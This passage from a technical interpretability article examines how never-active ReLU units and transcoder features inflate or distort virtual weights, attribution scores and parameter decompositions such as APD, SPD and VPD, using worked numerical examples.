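| | From unit 1 | From unit 2 | From unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To unit A | 4 | −1 | 200 |
| To unit B | −5 | 2 | −300 |

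On the three reference inputs, y is (1, 1), (0, 3) and (0, 6). These values give unit A sums of 4, 3 and 6 and unit B sums of −5, −3 and −6, so B is not active on any of the three inputs.

The two largest virtual weights come from unit 3, which always outputs zero, so they never change the sum of A or B. The virtual weights from units 1 and 2 into B change B's sum, but B still outputs zero, so they don't affect later layers. Only the virtual weights from units 1 and 2 into A, 4 and −1, describe connections that affect the result. A's output is exactly 4h₁ − h₂ on all three inputs.

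In general, if a fraction f of the earlier units and a fraction g of the later units are never active, the share of virtual weights that involve a never-active unit is

1 − (1 − f)(1 − g)

If half the units in each of two layers are never active, 75% of the virtual weights between the layers involve a never-active unit. Voita and colleagues found layers of the largest OPT model in which more than 70% of the units never fired. Between two such layers, more than 91% of the virtual weights would involve a never-active unit. Between one such layer and a later layer with no never-active units, the share would be more than 70%.

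### The size of the spurious weights

Two copies of the 512-input example layer, one after the other, have 2,048 × 2,048 virtual weights between them, or about 4.2 million. Only about 1 million of these join two live units. If the never-active units still have their random starting weights, a virtual weight between two of them is a sum of 512 products of random numbers, with a standard deviation of

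√512 × 0.02² ≈ 0.009

About two million virtual weights start from a silent unit. If the live units' input weights also have their typical starting length of 0.45, the largest of these two million should have a magnitude of about 0.047, which is five standard deviations. Two live units with weight vectors of that length have a virtual weight of 0.047 if the vectors' cosine similarity is 0.23. Any learned connection with a lower cosine similarity would rank below the strongest random one.

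Analysts often list the strongest inputs to a single unit. A live unit in the later layer has 1,024 silent inputs, and about a dozen of them should have virtual weights with magnitude above 0.023. If the unit has only five or six strong learned inputs, silent ones could fill many of the remaining places in a list of twenty.

Spurious virtual weights are largest for live units with long input weight vectors, which are also the units that respond most strongly to the stream. A virtual weight from a silent unit with random output weights has a standard deviation of 0.02 times the length of the target's input weight vector. If training has increased that length from 0.45 to 2, the standard deviation is 0.04 and the largest virtual weight from the 1,024 silent sources is about 0.14.

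Weight decay reduces the problem by shrinking the vectors of silent units, and when both units in a pair are silent, it shrinks both vectors. The table gives the standard deviation of virtual weights for units that were silent from the start of a 100,000-step run with AdamW and a learning rate of 0.0003. The calculation uses an assumed vector length of 0.45 for live units.

| Pair | Number of virtual weights | No decay | Decay 0.01 | Decay 0.1 |
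|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit silent | 2.1 million | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.0005 |
| Both units silent | 1.0 million | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.00002 |

With strong weight decay, virtual weights from never-active units are too small to appear in a list of the strongest connections. They would still affect an analysis of the distribution of all virtual weights, because 75% of the entries would cluster near zero and make the layers look sparsely connected.

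Units that died during training can have much larger virtual weights, because their output weights may still point in a direction that a later unit reads. If the dead unit's output weights and the later unit's input weights both have length 0.45, and the cosine between them is 0.5, the virtual weight is about 0.10. This is eleven standard deviations above zero, although the network no longer uses the connection.

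Silent units in a middle layer can also distort longer paths. To estimate how unit A in one layer affects unit C two MLP layers later, an analyst might multiply the virtual weights along each two-step path and sum the products over all the middle units. If 1,024 of the middle units are silent and have random weights, they add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0026 to the total. A path through one live unit with two strong virtual weights of 0.05 contributes 0.0025, so the noise could hide it.

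The same applies to output tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and unembedding rows of length 1, the token scores of a silent unit with random output weights would have a standard deviation of 0.02 and a maximum of about 0.085. Every unit has ten highest-scoring tokens, even if it never fires. Because related tokens often have similar vectors, the top ten for a random direction can seem to share a theme.

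Deleting the never-active units from both layers shrinks the matrix of virtual weights from 2,048 × 2,048 to 1,024 × 1,024 and removes all the spurious entries they create. These figures are calculated for the example layer. How many of the strongest virtual weights in a real network come from never-active units remains to be measured.

### Interference weights

Virtual weights between two live units can also be misleading. A network usually represents more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions (superposition), so the directions for different concepts must overlap, and two unrelated units can have a sizeable virtual weight between them. If that weight is irrelevant or harmful to the network's behaviour, it is called an interference weight.

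Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study a network small enough to show this directly. It compresses 100 features (input values that each stand for one concept) into 20 numbers with a matrix W, then tries to recover them:

output = max(0, WᵀWx + b)

The virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW. The network's task is to return each feature unchanged, so it needs only the 100 diagonal entries, which connect each feature to itself. The other 9,900 entries are interference. Some interference is unavoidable because when 100 vectors of length 1 share 20 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap between different vectors is at least 0.2.

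Each feature in this network is active on about 2% of the inputs, so deleting never-active units would remove nothing. Olah and colleagues trained a second network from a different random start. The diagonal weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

In that first model, an analyst could remove most of the interference by ignoring small weights. The researchers therefore built a harder version, in which the network must reproduce a sparse random pattern of connections between 128 features using only 16 dimensions. Real and interference weights then overlap in size, so no cutoff separates them. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) uses a learned ranking of the weights in a toy model of this kind, which has a 128 × 128 matrix of virtual weights. Setting all but the top-ranked weights to zero gave a lower loss than keeping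 the whole matrix, so some of the removed weights had been increasing the loss.

Ameisen and colleagues looked for interference in an 18-layer language model by replacing its MLP layers with a large set of learned features, each meant to represent one concept. They examined the virtual weights of 1,000 of these features, using a sample of about 150 million tokens. Many of the weights joined features that were never active on the same token in this sample, including a significant proportion of the largest positive weights, those above the 99.9999th percentile. The researchers say this suggests interference but doesn't prove it, because a larger sample might include tokens on which both features fire.

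Their count may also include connections to never-active features. The researchers sampled 1,000 features that fired on addition problems, so all of these were live, but they counted connections from them to all other features. If one of those other features never fired, every connection to it would count as unused. Checking whether the feature at the other end ever fires would separate these connections from interference.

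*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows interference in a trained transformer. The model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and no normalization, so its virtual weights need no correction for rescaling. The article replaces the MLP layer's 1,024 ReLU units with a transcoder, a wider network that imitates the layer with only a few of its 4,096 features active at a time. It then multiplies the weights along the paths between tokens, positions, features and output scores, which gives about 331 million virtual weights.

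The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to an output token promotes "utions". The sequence "INutions" never occurs in the training data, so this weight can only make the predictions worse. Deleting never-active units would not remove it, because "IN" occurs in the text and the model has to predict "utions" in other contexts.

The article measures each virtual weight's effectiveness, which is how much removing it would change the output probabilities, and its helpfulness, which is how much removing it would raise the loss. Pruning the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss from 3.38 by about 0.01 nats (units of the model's prediction error), and pruning 85% raised it by 0.07. Pruning the smallest weights first raised the loss far more at every level of pruning, in all six families of virtual weights except negative weights from features to output tokens.

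This comparison supports using activity data when reading virtual weights, but it does not measure the effect of never-active units. Most of the ineffective weights probably connect live components. In a network with many never-active units that kept their starting weights, pruning by size would also keep many of those units' useless connections and remove small weights that the network needs.

The article also labels 12.7% of a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights as "dead", meaning that removing any one of them had no measured effect on the loss. The 12.7% figure is not the share of units or features that are never active. Only 4.8% of all 331 million virtual weights have an effectiveness of exactly zero, so most of the dead weights in the sample probably affect the output, but too little to measurably change the loss.

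### Scores that take activity into account

A virtual weight does nothing while its source is silent, so several scores multiply it by a measure of activity. Ameisen and colleagues use two. For a virtual weight V from unit i to unit j, the expected residual attribution is

V × average(hᵢ, counted as zero wherever unit j is inactive)

and the target-weighted version is

V × average(hᵢhⱼ) / average(hⱼ)

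The second version gives more weight to tokens on which the target fires strongly, because weak activations often mix several unrelated meanings. Averaged over the three reference inputs, the scores for the small example are:

| Connection | Virtual weight | Expected attribution | Target-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 to A | 4 | 5.33 | 5.85 |
| Unit 2 to A | −1 | −1.00 | −1.15 |
| Unit 3 to A | 200 | 0 | 0 |
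| Unit 1 to B | −5 | 0 | undefined |
| Unit 2 to B | 2 | 0 | undefined |
| Unit 3 to B | −300 | 0 | undefined |

Unit 3's connections to A score zero under both measures because h₃ is always zero. The expected attributions for A add up to 4.33, its average output. The target-weighted score for B is undefined because B's average output is zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. Software might return an error or a placeholder value in such a case. Deleting the never-active units first avoids the problem.

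*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses a score called Fisher effectiveness, which estimates how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities. For a connection V from feature i to output token j, it is

½ V² × average(hᵢ² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ))

where pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to token j. The score is zero if the feature never fires and small if the token is never a plausible next word when the feature is active. This second property explains how the connection from "IN" to "utions" can be large but score about a thousand times lower than the most effective connections from "IN".

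These scores automatically filter out never-active sources and much of the interference, which deletion cannot remove. But they depend much more heavily on the data, because they rescale every virtual weight by a statistic for that pair of units. The two example layers require 4.2 million of these statistics, compared with 4,096 recorded maxima for deletion.

Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights get strong target-weighted scores, so the scores do more than remove the large interference weights. *Circuit Insights* (2025) also notes that the target-weighted score can differ significantly from the original weights, and says that depending on a dataset makes it less reliable as a weight-based method. An analyst can delete the never-active units first, read the remaining virtual weights as they are, and then use a score to check which of them the network uses.

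Another approach is to keep only the features that are active on a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues examined features that fired on at least 10 of 10,000 two-digit addition problems, and found that most of the connections among them made sense. For example, a feature that detects one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 promotes answers ending in 5. This works like deletion with addition problems as the reference data, so it also removes features that are active on other kinds of text, and the remaining connections describe only addition.

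### Negative weights that keep a unit silent

A strong negative virtual weight can keep its target from ever firing. On the reference data, unit B's sum is −5h₁ + 2h₂, which is −5, −3 and −6 on the three inputs. Removing only the weight of −5 changes the sums to 0, 2 and 4, so B fires on the second and third inputs. An analyst might still conclude that any virtual weight into B is safe to remove, because B is never active on the reference data and all of these weights therefore have an expected attribution of zero.

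Removing all the virtual weights into B would keep it inactive, but only because it has no bias. If B had a bias of 1, its sums would be −4, −2 and −5, so it would still never fire. Removing all its incoming virtual weights would then make its sum 1 on every input, so it would always fire. The same can happen in parameter decompositions, where masking parts of a weight matrix can make a never-active unit fire.

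*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* handles part of this problem with a counterfactual version of its score. For connections into a feature, it calculates how the feature's output would change without the weight. For a ReLU unit this is

hⱼ − max(0, sumⱼ − hᵢV)

where sumⱼ is the unit's weighted sum plus bias. For the connection from unit 1 to B on the second reference input, the result is 0 − max(0, −3 + 5) = −2. The score is no longer zero, so an analyst can see that the weight is holding B silent. If the source is silent, the score remains zero, because removing the weight would change nothing.

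The counterfactual score considers one weight at a time, so it can miss a unit that either of two weights would keep silent on its own. Suppose a unit has a bias of 1 and two sources that each contribute −2 to its sum on every input, for a total of −3. Removing one weight raises the sum only to −1, which leaves the unit silent, so both weights score zero. The unit fires only when both are removed, which raises the sum to 1.

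Deleting the whole unit avoids these problems because it removes the bias along with the weights, so the unit cannot become active later. Deletion is also an edit to the network's actual parameters. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* points out that no such edit removes a single virtual weight on its own, because each one is a product of two vectors that also determine many other virtual weights.

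Negative weights into a live unit, by contrast, can determine when the unit fires. Ameisen and colleagues describe "can't answer" features that are inactive when features for a known person or fact suppress them. An analyst needs to know about this suppression to explain why the model answers a question. The researchers warn that two features connected by a large negative weight may never be active together, because the source prevents the target from firing. A score based on how often two features are active together would therefore be low or zero for such a connection.

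In the one-layer model, for example, one transcoder feature fires mainly on line breaks in computer code. Some of its most effective incoming weights are negative ones from other whitespace tokens. Attention sends the feature similar signals on line breaks and on other whitespace, and the negative weights stop it from firing strongly on the wrong tokens. An analyst who looked only for pairs that fire together would miss part of how the feature works.

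An analyst should therefore check whether the target unit ever fires before interpreting a strong negative weight. If it never fires, the analyst can remove the whole unit. If it fires on some reference inputs, the weight may be an important part of the mechanism, and the analyst should keep it unless a test shows that it doesn't affect the network's output.

### Never-active features in transcoders

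Many studies of virtual weights use transcoders, because single MLP units often respond to several unrelated concepts. The transcoder that Dunefsky and colleagues describe is itself a wide ReLU layer:

z = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

A transcoder learns to produce the same output as an MLP layer from the same input, with a penalty on the size of its feature activations z so that few features are active at once. The virtual weight between two transcoder features is the dot product of the earlier feature's column of W_dec and the later feature's row of W_enc.

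A transcoder learns only from the MLP layer's inputs and outputs. A never-active unit contributes nothing to the outputs, so its weights cannot affect the transcoder or the virtual weights between transcoder features. But a transcoder can have never-active features of its own, and their virtual weights are as meaningless as those of never-active units in the original layer.

Such features can keep their starting weights for the same reason silent MLP units do, since the sparsity penalty also has zero gradient for a ReLU feature that never fires. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* trained its transcoder with Adam and no weight decay, so the weights of a never-active feature would stay unchanged.

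That transcoder and the one that Ameisen and colleagues used have a variant of ReLU called JumpReLU, which outputs zero until the sum passes a learned threshold. Training uses an artificial gradient that can also reach inactive features, so their encoder weights may still change. A feature's decoder weights, however, still have zero gradient whenever its output is zero.

The starting values determine how much this matters. Ameisen and colleagues start each decoder weight at a random value between −1/√(L·d) and 1/√(L·d), where L is the number of layers and d is the width of the stream. In an 18-layer model, the decoder vector that a feature writes to one layer starts with a length of about 0.14, whatever d is. Their features write to all later layers, so a feature's virtual weight to a distant feature depends on the sum of several of these vectors. The sum of nine has a length of about 0.4.

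In the one-layer model, each transcoder feature takes part in 29,696 virtual weights, which connect it to output tokens and, both directly and through the four attention heads, to input tokens and positions. A few hundred never-active features would therefore add several million meaningless virtual weights. The article reports about 15.9 million virtual weights with an effectiveness of exactly zero. If every virtual weight of a never-active feature had zero effectiveness, at most 534 of the 4,096 features (13%) could be never-active. The true number is probably lower, because some of the zeros must come from other causes, such as tokens that never appear together in the text.

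The training method also made it unlikely that features would be dead from the start. Before training, the researchers set the encoder biases so that each feature's sum was positive on about half of the inputs. Features can still die later, when the sparsity penalty pushes their activity down.

Researchers already count inactive features when they evaluate learned dictionaries. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which compares the internal features of two models, counts a feature as dead if it has not activated on any of the last 10 million training tokens. If those tokens were independent samples, this would put a single dead feature's firing rate below about 1 in 3.3 million. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) adjusts for features that never activate when it analyses interference in sparse autoencoders. It also finds that interference depends both on which features are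 active together and on how much their directions overlap.

The same deletion procedure works for transcoders, with W_enc and W_dec in place of W_in and W_out. In a JumpReLU transcoder, a feature counts as silent if its pre-activation never exceeds its learned threshold, which may be above zero. The reference data should include the kinds of text the transcoder was trained on, because a transcoder trained on both web pages and conversations may have features that fire on only one of them.

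## Effect on parameter decompositions

Parameter decomposition methods run data through the network to find out which parts of its weights are needed for each input. The main methods also require the parts to add up to the original weights, including the weights of units that never fire. Some part has to hold those weights, but the data do little to determine which one.

### Three methods and their losses

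Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each APD part is a complete set of weights, as large as the network itself. Training adjusts the parts to lower three losses:

- The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the parts.
- The minimality loss compares the network's output with the output of only the k most important parts for that input. APD estimates importance from gradients.
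- The simplicity loss adds up λᵖ over the singular values λ of every matrix in the parts in use, with p between 0 and 1. It is lower for parts of low rank.

APD needs a lot of memory, and a good value of k is hard to know in advance. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, proposed a cheaper method, SPD. It splits each weight matrix separately into subcomponents, which are rank-one matrices u vᵀ. A trained function predicts each subcomponent's causal importance g, a number from 0 to 1, on each input. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask

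m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is uniform between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays whole, while one with g = 0 can shrink by any amount. If the predictions are right, the output should stay the same whatever r is. The full loss is

L = L_faithfulness + β₁ L_stochastic + β₂ L_layerwise + β₃ L_importance

L_stochastic measures how much the output changes with masks on all the matrices at once, and L_layerwise measures the change with masks on one layer at a time. L_importance is the sum of gᵖ over all the subcomponents. Neither APD nor SPD decomposes biases, which stay active on every input.

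In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues scaled the approach to a small language model with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Random masks rarely hit the worst combination, so VPD also runs an optimizer that searches for the values of r that change the output most. Its loss has five terms:

L = β₁ L_adversarial + β₂ L_stochastic + β₃ L_importance + β₄ L_frequency + β₅ L_Δ

L_frequency multiplies each subcomponent's gᵖ by log₂(1 + S), where S is the total of gᵖ for that subcomponent over the batch. This makes a subcomponent that serves two unrelated computations more expensive than two that serve one each. L_Δ is the mean squared size of the Δ-component, the remainder left when the subcomponents are subtracted from the original matrix:

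Δ = W − (u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …)

The subcomponents and Δ together therefore always add up to W exactly.

The losses treat the weights of a never-active unit very differently:

| Loss | Method | Effect of a never-active unit's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, or the penalty on Δ | All three | Count as much as any other weights |
| Output reconstruction | All three | None, unless leaving out or masking a part makes the unit fire |
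| Importance and frequency | SPD, VPD | None, unless the unit needs a part in order to stay silent |
| Simplicity | APD | Count if they belong to a part in use |

### A layer with a silent third row

Suppose W_in has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (a, b), the units have no biases, and the inputs x₁ and x₂ are never negative. If neither a nor b is positive, unit 3 never fires. Suppose also that the network's output depends on units 1 and 2 whenever they fire.

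In a subcomponent u vᵀ of W_in, the reading vector v has one entry for each input number, and u has one entry for each unit. Two subcomponents are enough to build this matrix if they absorb the silent row. A third can also hold the row by itself:

| Decomposition | Subcomponent 1 | Subcomponent 2 | Subcomponent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbed | u = (1, 0, a), v = (1, 0) | u = (0, 1, b), v = (0, 1) | None |
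| Separate | u = (1, 0, 0), v = (1, 0) | u = (0, 1, 0), v = (0, 1) | u = (0, 0, 1), v = (a, b) |

Both add up to W_in exactly, so the faithfulness loss is zero in both cases, as is the penalty on Δ. With masks m₁, m₂ and m₃, unit 3's sum is

m₁ax₁ + m₂bx₂ in the absorbed decomposition

m₃(ax₁ + bx₂) in the separate one

Neither sum can be positive, so unit 3 stays inactive under every mask. Units 1 and 2 have the same sums in both decompositions, m₁x₁ and m₂x₂, so the outputs match. Subcomponent 1 is necessary when x₁ is positive, and subcomponent 2 when x₂ is positive. Subcomponent 3 is never necessary, so its importance is zero and it adds nothing to the importance and frequency losses. All the SPD and VPD losses are therefore equal for the two decompositions.

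They also tie for every decomposition between these two. For example, subcomponent 1 could hold a third of a, and subcomponent 3 the rest. A different random start could lead to a different split.

APD's simplicity loss breaks the tie in favor of the separate decomposition. Part 1's matrix has a singular value of √(1 + a²) in the absorbed decomposition and 1 in the separate one. The loss covers only the parts in use, so it is lowest when the silent row is in a part that the network never uses. SPD dropped this loss because its subcomponents are already rank-one.

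VPD's training schedule probably leads to a mixture. Before the main training, Bushnaq and colleagues ran 400 warm-up steps that adjusted only u and v to make Δ small. Every weight counts equally in these steps, so the warm-up would spread the silent rows over many subcomponents. The reconstruction losses then have zero gradient for a silent unit's entries in u, for the same reason that the training loss did in the original network. Only the penalty on Δ changes these entries, and once Δ is small, nothing separates them from the subcomponents that hold them. This is a prediction from the training rules, not a measured result.

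### When masking makes a silent unit fire

The tie depends on unit 3 staying inactive under every mask. Let a = 1 and b = −2, so that unit 3's sum is x₁ − 2x₂, and give unit 2 a bias of −1. Unit 3 is still never active on the inputs (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), but now only because the negative contribution from x₂ at least cancels the positive one from x₁. The absorbed decomposition puts these two contributions in different subcomponents.

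On the input (1, 1), unit 2's sum plus bias is zero, so unit 2 does not need subcomponent 2. If the mask m shrinks that subcomponent, unit 3's sum becomes 1 − 2m, and unit 3 fires when m is below one half. To prevent this, subcomponent 2 needs an importance of at least one half:

| Input | Output of unit 2 | Unit 3's sum, no masking | Unit 3's sum, subcomponent 2 masked | Importance of subcomponent 2, absorbed | Importance of subcomponent 2, separate |
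|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | −1 | 1 − 2m | 0.5 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 − 2m | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | −3 | 1 − 4m | 1 | 1 |

Subcomponent 1 has an importance of 1 on all three inputs in both decompositions. In the separate decomposition, subcomponent 3 has an importance of zero because masking it only moves unit 3's sum closer to zero. The total importance is therefore 5.5 for the absorbed decomposition and 4 for the separate one, so training should end up closer to the separate one.

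The size of this difference depends on unit 3's output weights. If they are (p, q), activating the unit adds its output times (p, q) to the layer's output. With random masks on subcomponent 2, unit 3's average output is 0.25 on the input (1, 1), while an adversary can raise it to 1 by removing the subcomponent. If weight decay has shrunk p and q to nearly zero, both have little effect on the layer's output. The importance of subcomponent 2 could then stay near zero, and the losses would again be nearly equal.

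Even when the losses rule out the absorbed decomposition, they allow others. For example, suppose subcomponent 1 has u = (1, 0, −1) and subcomponent 3 has the reading vector (2, −2). Row 3 still adds up to (1, −2). Unit 3's sum, −x₁ + m₃(2x₁ − 2x₂), is never positive on the three inputs for any m₃ between 0 and 1. The total importance is again 4. Subcomponent 1's u vector now has length √2 instead of 1, but the network computes the same function.

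Without the bias, unit 2 would fire on all three inputs. Both subcomponents would then have an importance of 1 on every input in either decomposition, and the two decompositions would again have equal losses. Masking can activate a silent unit only if the active units do not depend on the subcomponents that keep it silent.

### Subcomponents that only hold a unit off

A positive bias on the silent unit reverses the preference. Unit 3 of the original three-unit layer has input weights (−3, 1) and a bias of 1, and is silent on the inputs (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). Suppose subcomponent 3 alone holds this unit's row. SPD does not mask biases, so masking the subcomponent by m changes the weighted sums plus bias to 1 − 3m, 1 − 2m and 1 − 5m. The unit then fires if m is below 1/3, 1/2 or 1/5, respectively.

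Subcomponent 3 therefore needs importances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/5, so it counts as partly necessary on every reference input. An analyst would see a mechanism that is always in use, but it only keeps a unit that contributes nothing from activating.

In this case, absorbing unit 3's row gives a total importance of 5, compared with about 6 for the separate decomposition. The live rows are (1, 0) and (1, 1). Two subcomponents, one with u = (1, 0, −4) and v = (1, 0) and the other with u = (0, 1, 1) and v = (1, 1), add up to all three rows. On all three inputs, the live units require the first subcomponent, which reads x₁. Its mask is therefore always 1, and its −4 keeps unit 3 silent whatever the other mask is.

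The gap grows during VPD training because the exponent p in gᵖ falls from 2 to 0.4. The importances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/5 together add about 0.4 to the total at p = 2 and about 1.9 at p = 0.4.

The same mechanism affects the Δ-component, whose importance is always zero. If Δ held the row (−3, 1), training could mask it on any input, and unit 3 would fire. The output losses would then push the row back into the subcomponents. In layers without biases, masking a whole row leaves a sum of zero, so this problem does not arise.

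### Reading vectors in the output matrix

In W_out, unlike in W_in, the reading vector v has one entry for each unit and u is a direction in the layer's output. A never-active unit's entry in v is multiplied by an output of zero, so it has no effect however W_out is masked. The entry can have an effect only if a mask on W_in or an earlier layer activates the unit.

In the three-unit layer, the columns of W_out are (1, 1), (−1, 2) and (p, q). Two subcomponents can hold all three columns:

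u₁ = (1, 1), v₁ = (1, 0, r)

u₂ = (−1, 2), v₂ = (0, 1, s)

The third column requires r − s = p and r + 2s = q, which gives r = (2p + q)/3 and s = (q − p)/3. With p = 100 and q = −100, r is about 33 and s is about −67.

On the reference data, the first subcomponent passes on the output of unit 1 and the second passes on the output of unit 2. But judging by their reading vectors, (1, 0, 33) and (0, 1, −67), both appear to read almost entirely from unit 3, in nearly opposite directions (their cosine similarity is about −0.999). With the third entry removed, the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular.

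The column could instead be a separate third subcomponent with u = (100, −100) and v = (0, 0, 1). The SPD and VPD losses on the outputs and importances are the same either way.

In a gated ReLU layer, the matrix that computes the second, ungated sum behaves similarly, because masking it cannot make a unit fire if the unit's gate is never positive. The row that computes the gate behaves like a row of W_in.

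### Norms, similarities and counts

Three summaries of a decomposition can change because of silent units, and the example layer, with its 1,024 silent units, shows by how much.

Silent units can increase the length of a subcomponent's vectors. Suppose that a subcomponent of W_in has a reading vector of length 1 and absorbs the silent weights along that direction. Its u vector then gains 1,024 entries with a combined length of about 0.02 × √1,024, or 0.64. If the entries for live units have length 1, the total length rises to 1.19. If they have length 0.3, it rises to 0.71, more than twice the true value.

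VPD uses this length directly. Bushnaq and colleagues define a subcomponent's activation as ‖u‖(v·x), where x is the input to the matrix, so that they can compare activations across subcomponents. Silent entries in u would inflate this activation, especially for weak subcomponents. Strong weight decay prevents most of the error. If the silent weights have shrunk to 5% of their starting size, the length of 0.3 becomes only about 0.302.

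Silent entries also change the similarity between subcomponents. Suppose two runs of a decomposition find the same subcomponent, and the live entries of its u vector are identical in both runs, with length 1. If the silent entries have length 0.64 in both runs but are unrelated, the cosine similarity of the two u vectors is 1/1.41, or 0.71. If the live entries have length 0.5, it is 0.38. An analyst might conclude that the two runs had found different mechanisms.

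Silent rows can increase the number of subcomponents by raising the rank of W_in. Random silent rows give W_in a rank of 512 even if the live rows use only 100 input directions, so at least 512 rank-one subcomponents are needed to reproduce it. If the subcomponents for the live rows read only those 100 directions, at least 412 more are needed to hold the silent rows. Most of these would have zero importance, so they would add to a count of all subcomponents with sizeable weights but not to a count of those in use. The count of those in use would also rise if biases made some of them necessary to keep units silent.

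### How much the Δ-component helps

VPD's Δ-component can hold the silent weights, so they don't need a subcomponent. In the separate decomposition above, Δ could replace subcomponent 3 and hold the row (a, b). The remaining subcomponents would then all describe live units, and the parts would still add up to the original weights. Δ can have any rank, so it could hold all 1,024 silent rows of the example layer at once.

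The penalty on Δ works against this. Bushnaq and colleagues added it because a Δ of high rank can perform complicated computations, and the output losses do not fully prevent this. They set its coefficient to 10⁷. At the final training step, the mean squared entry of Δ was 0.0000024, so the penalty contributed about 24 to a total loss of 24.62, and the other four terms together contributed about 0.6.

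Suppose a ReLU network has the same matrix sizes as their model, and half its MLP units are never active and have kept starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.02. MLP weights make up two thirds of the weights that VPD decomposes, so the silent units hold one third. Leaving their weights in Δ would give a mean squared entry of about 0.00013 and a penalty of about 1,300. Moving them into the subcomponents removes the penalty and barely increases the other loss terms, as long as there are enough subcomponents. If weight decay had shrunk these weights to 5% of their starting size, the penalty would be about 3.3, still several times the sum of the other terms. With these settings, Δ would therefore hold very little of the silent rows.

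A smaller coefficient would leave more of the silent weights in Δ. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend raising the coefficient by factors of ten until the network works almost as well without Δ as with it, and say that overshooting considerably is safe. Silent weights do not affect that test, because removing them leaves the network's output unchanged, at least in a layer without biases. Overshooting, however, moves them into the subcomponents. An analyst who stopped at the smallest coefficient that passes the test would give Δ the best chance of holding them.

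Their decomposition passes the test. Their model's prediction loss on held-out text was 2.71, and it was 2.72 with all the subcomponents in place and Δ removed. Δ therefore contributes almost nothing to the model's predictions. The comparison doesn't show where silent weights would end up, since the loss would be about the same wherever they were. The loss was 2.84 with random masks on the subcomponents and 2.99 with the causal importances as masks.

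### Unused subcomponents are not silent units

VPD decomposed 24 weight matrices of this model, which has four layers and 67 million parameters, into 38,912 subcomponents. At the end, 9,972 of them were alive, meaning that their average causal importance was above one in a million. The other 28,940, or 74%, were unused. This percentage is the share of unused subcomponents, which is a different measure from the share of never-active units, also high in some ReLU networks.

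A layer whose units all fire can still have unused subcomponents. If one entry of the layer's input is always zero, a subcomponent that reads only that entry has no effect on the output, even if it writes to every unit in the layer. Conversely, in the absorbed decomposition, unit 3 never fires, but both subcomponents that hold its weights are in use.

The number of unused subcomponents mostly reflects how many the researchers chose to start with. Bushnaq and colleagues advise starting with more than necessary, then looking for a sharp drop in the average importances to see how many are in use. In their model, every layer started with 9,728 subcomponents, but the number alive varied from 848 in the second layer to 3,709 in the first.

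The model gives no direct evidence about never-active ReLU units because it uses GELU, a smooth activation function whose output is rarely exactly zero. The researchers trained it with a weight decay of 0.1, which would shrink the weights of any nearly silent unit. A direct test would need a ReLU network whose never-active units are known, ideally trained without weight decay.

When an adversary had 20 steps to choose masks for this model's unimportant subcomponents, the model's output distribution differed from the original by a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) of 0.83. With 160 steps, the divergence was 25. Some of this may come from interference between parts that are in use elsewhere, which Bushnaq and colleagues discuss. In a ReLU network, an adversary could also damage the output by choosing masks that activate silent units with large output weights.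 An analyst could mistake this damage for a flaw in how the decomposition describes the live units.

### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

A method that doesn't require the parts to add up to the weights might avoid the problem. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) proposes one, L3D. For each input, L3D measures the divergence D between the network's output and its output for another, randomly chosen input, then computes the gradient of D with respect to all the network's weights.

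L3D looks for a set of directions in the space of weights, called subnetworks, that can reconstruct any such gradient from a few directions at a time. It learns two matrices. V_in converts a gradient into one number per subnetwork, and V_out converts the largest of these numbers back into a gradient. The training loss is

L = ‖∇D − V_out Λ V_in ∇D‖ / ‖∇D‖

where Λ keeps the largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The subnetworks are the columns of V_out.

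A never-active ReLU unit has zero gradient for all its weights on every input, so L3D's reconstruction target for those weights is also zero. Any subnetwork with a nonzero entry for one of these weights would add to the error whenever L3D used it. Training should therefore drive those entries towards zero, and the size of the weights does not affect the calculation. The entries of V_in for these weights multiply zeros, so they stay arbitrary, but nobody reads them as part of a subnetwork.

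A drawback of L3D is that its subnetworks no longer account for the weights. They show the directions in which small weight changes would affect the output, so an analyst can't use them to work out what share of a matrix a mechanism explains. Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D mainly on small models with known structure, with preliminary results on a real transformer and an image network. The simplest test squeezes five features into two dimensions. Its reconstruction error was 19%, which they attribute to interference between the features. They also found that moving the weights along a subnetwork is not always a straightforward way to turn off a computation.

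### Decomposing what a matrix does to its inputs

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that a weight matrix usually has many possible decompositions, and that the weights alone don't determine which of them reflect mechanisms the model uses. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), drops the summing requirement. It learns a set of features for the network's activations together with one rank-one weight component per feature, and a component is switched on only when its feature is active. The components must reproduce the result of multiplying each input x by the matrix W:

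L_internal = average of ‖Wx − ŷ‖²

where ŷ is the sum of the components that are on, each applied to x. Two further terms make the features reconstruct the activations and keep them sparse.

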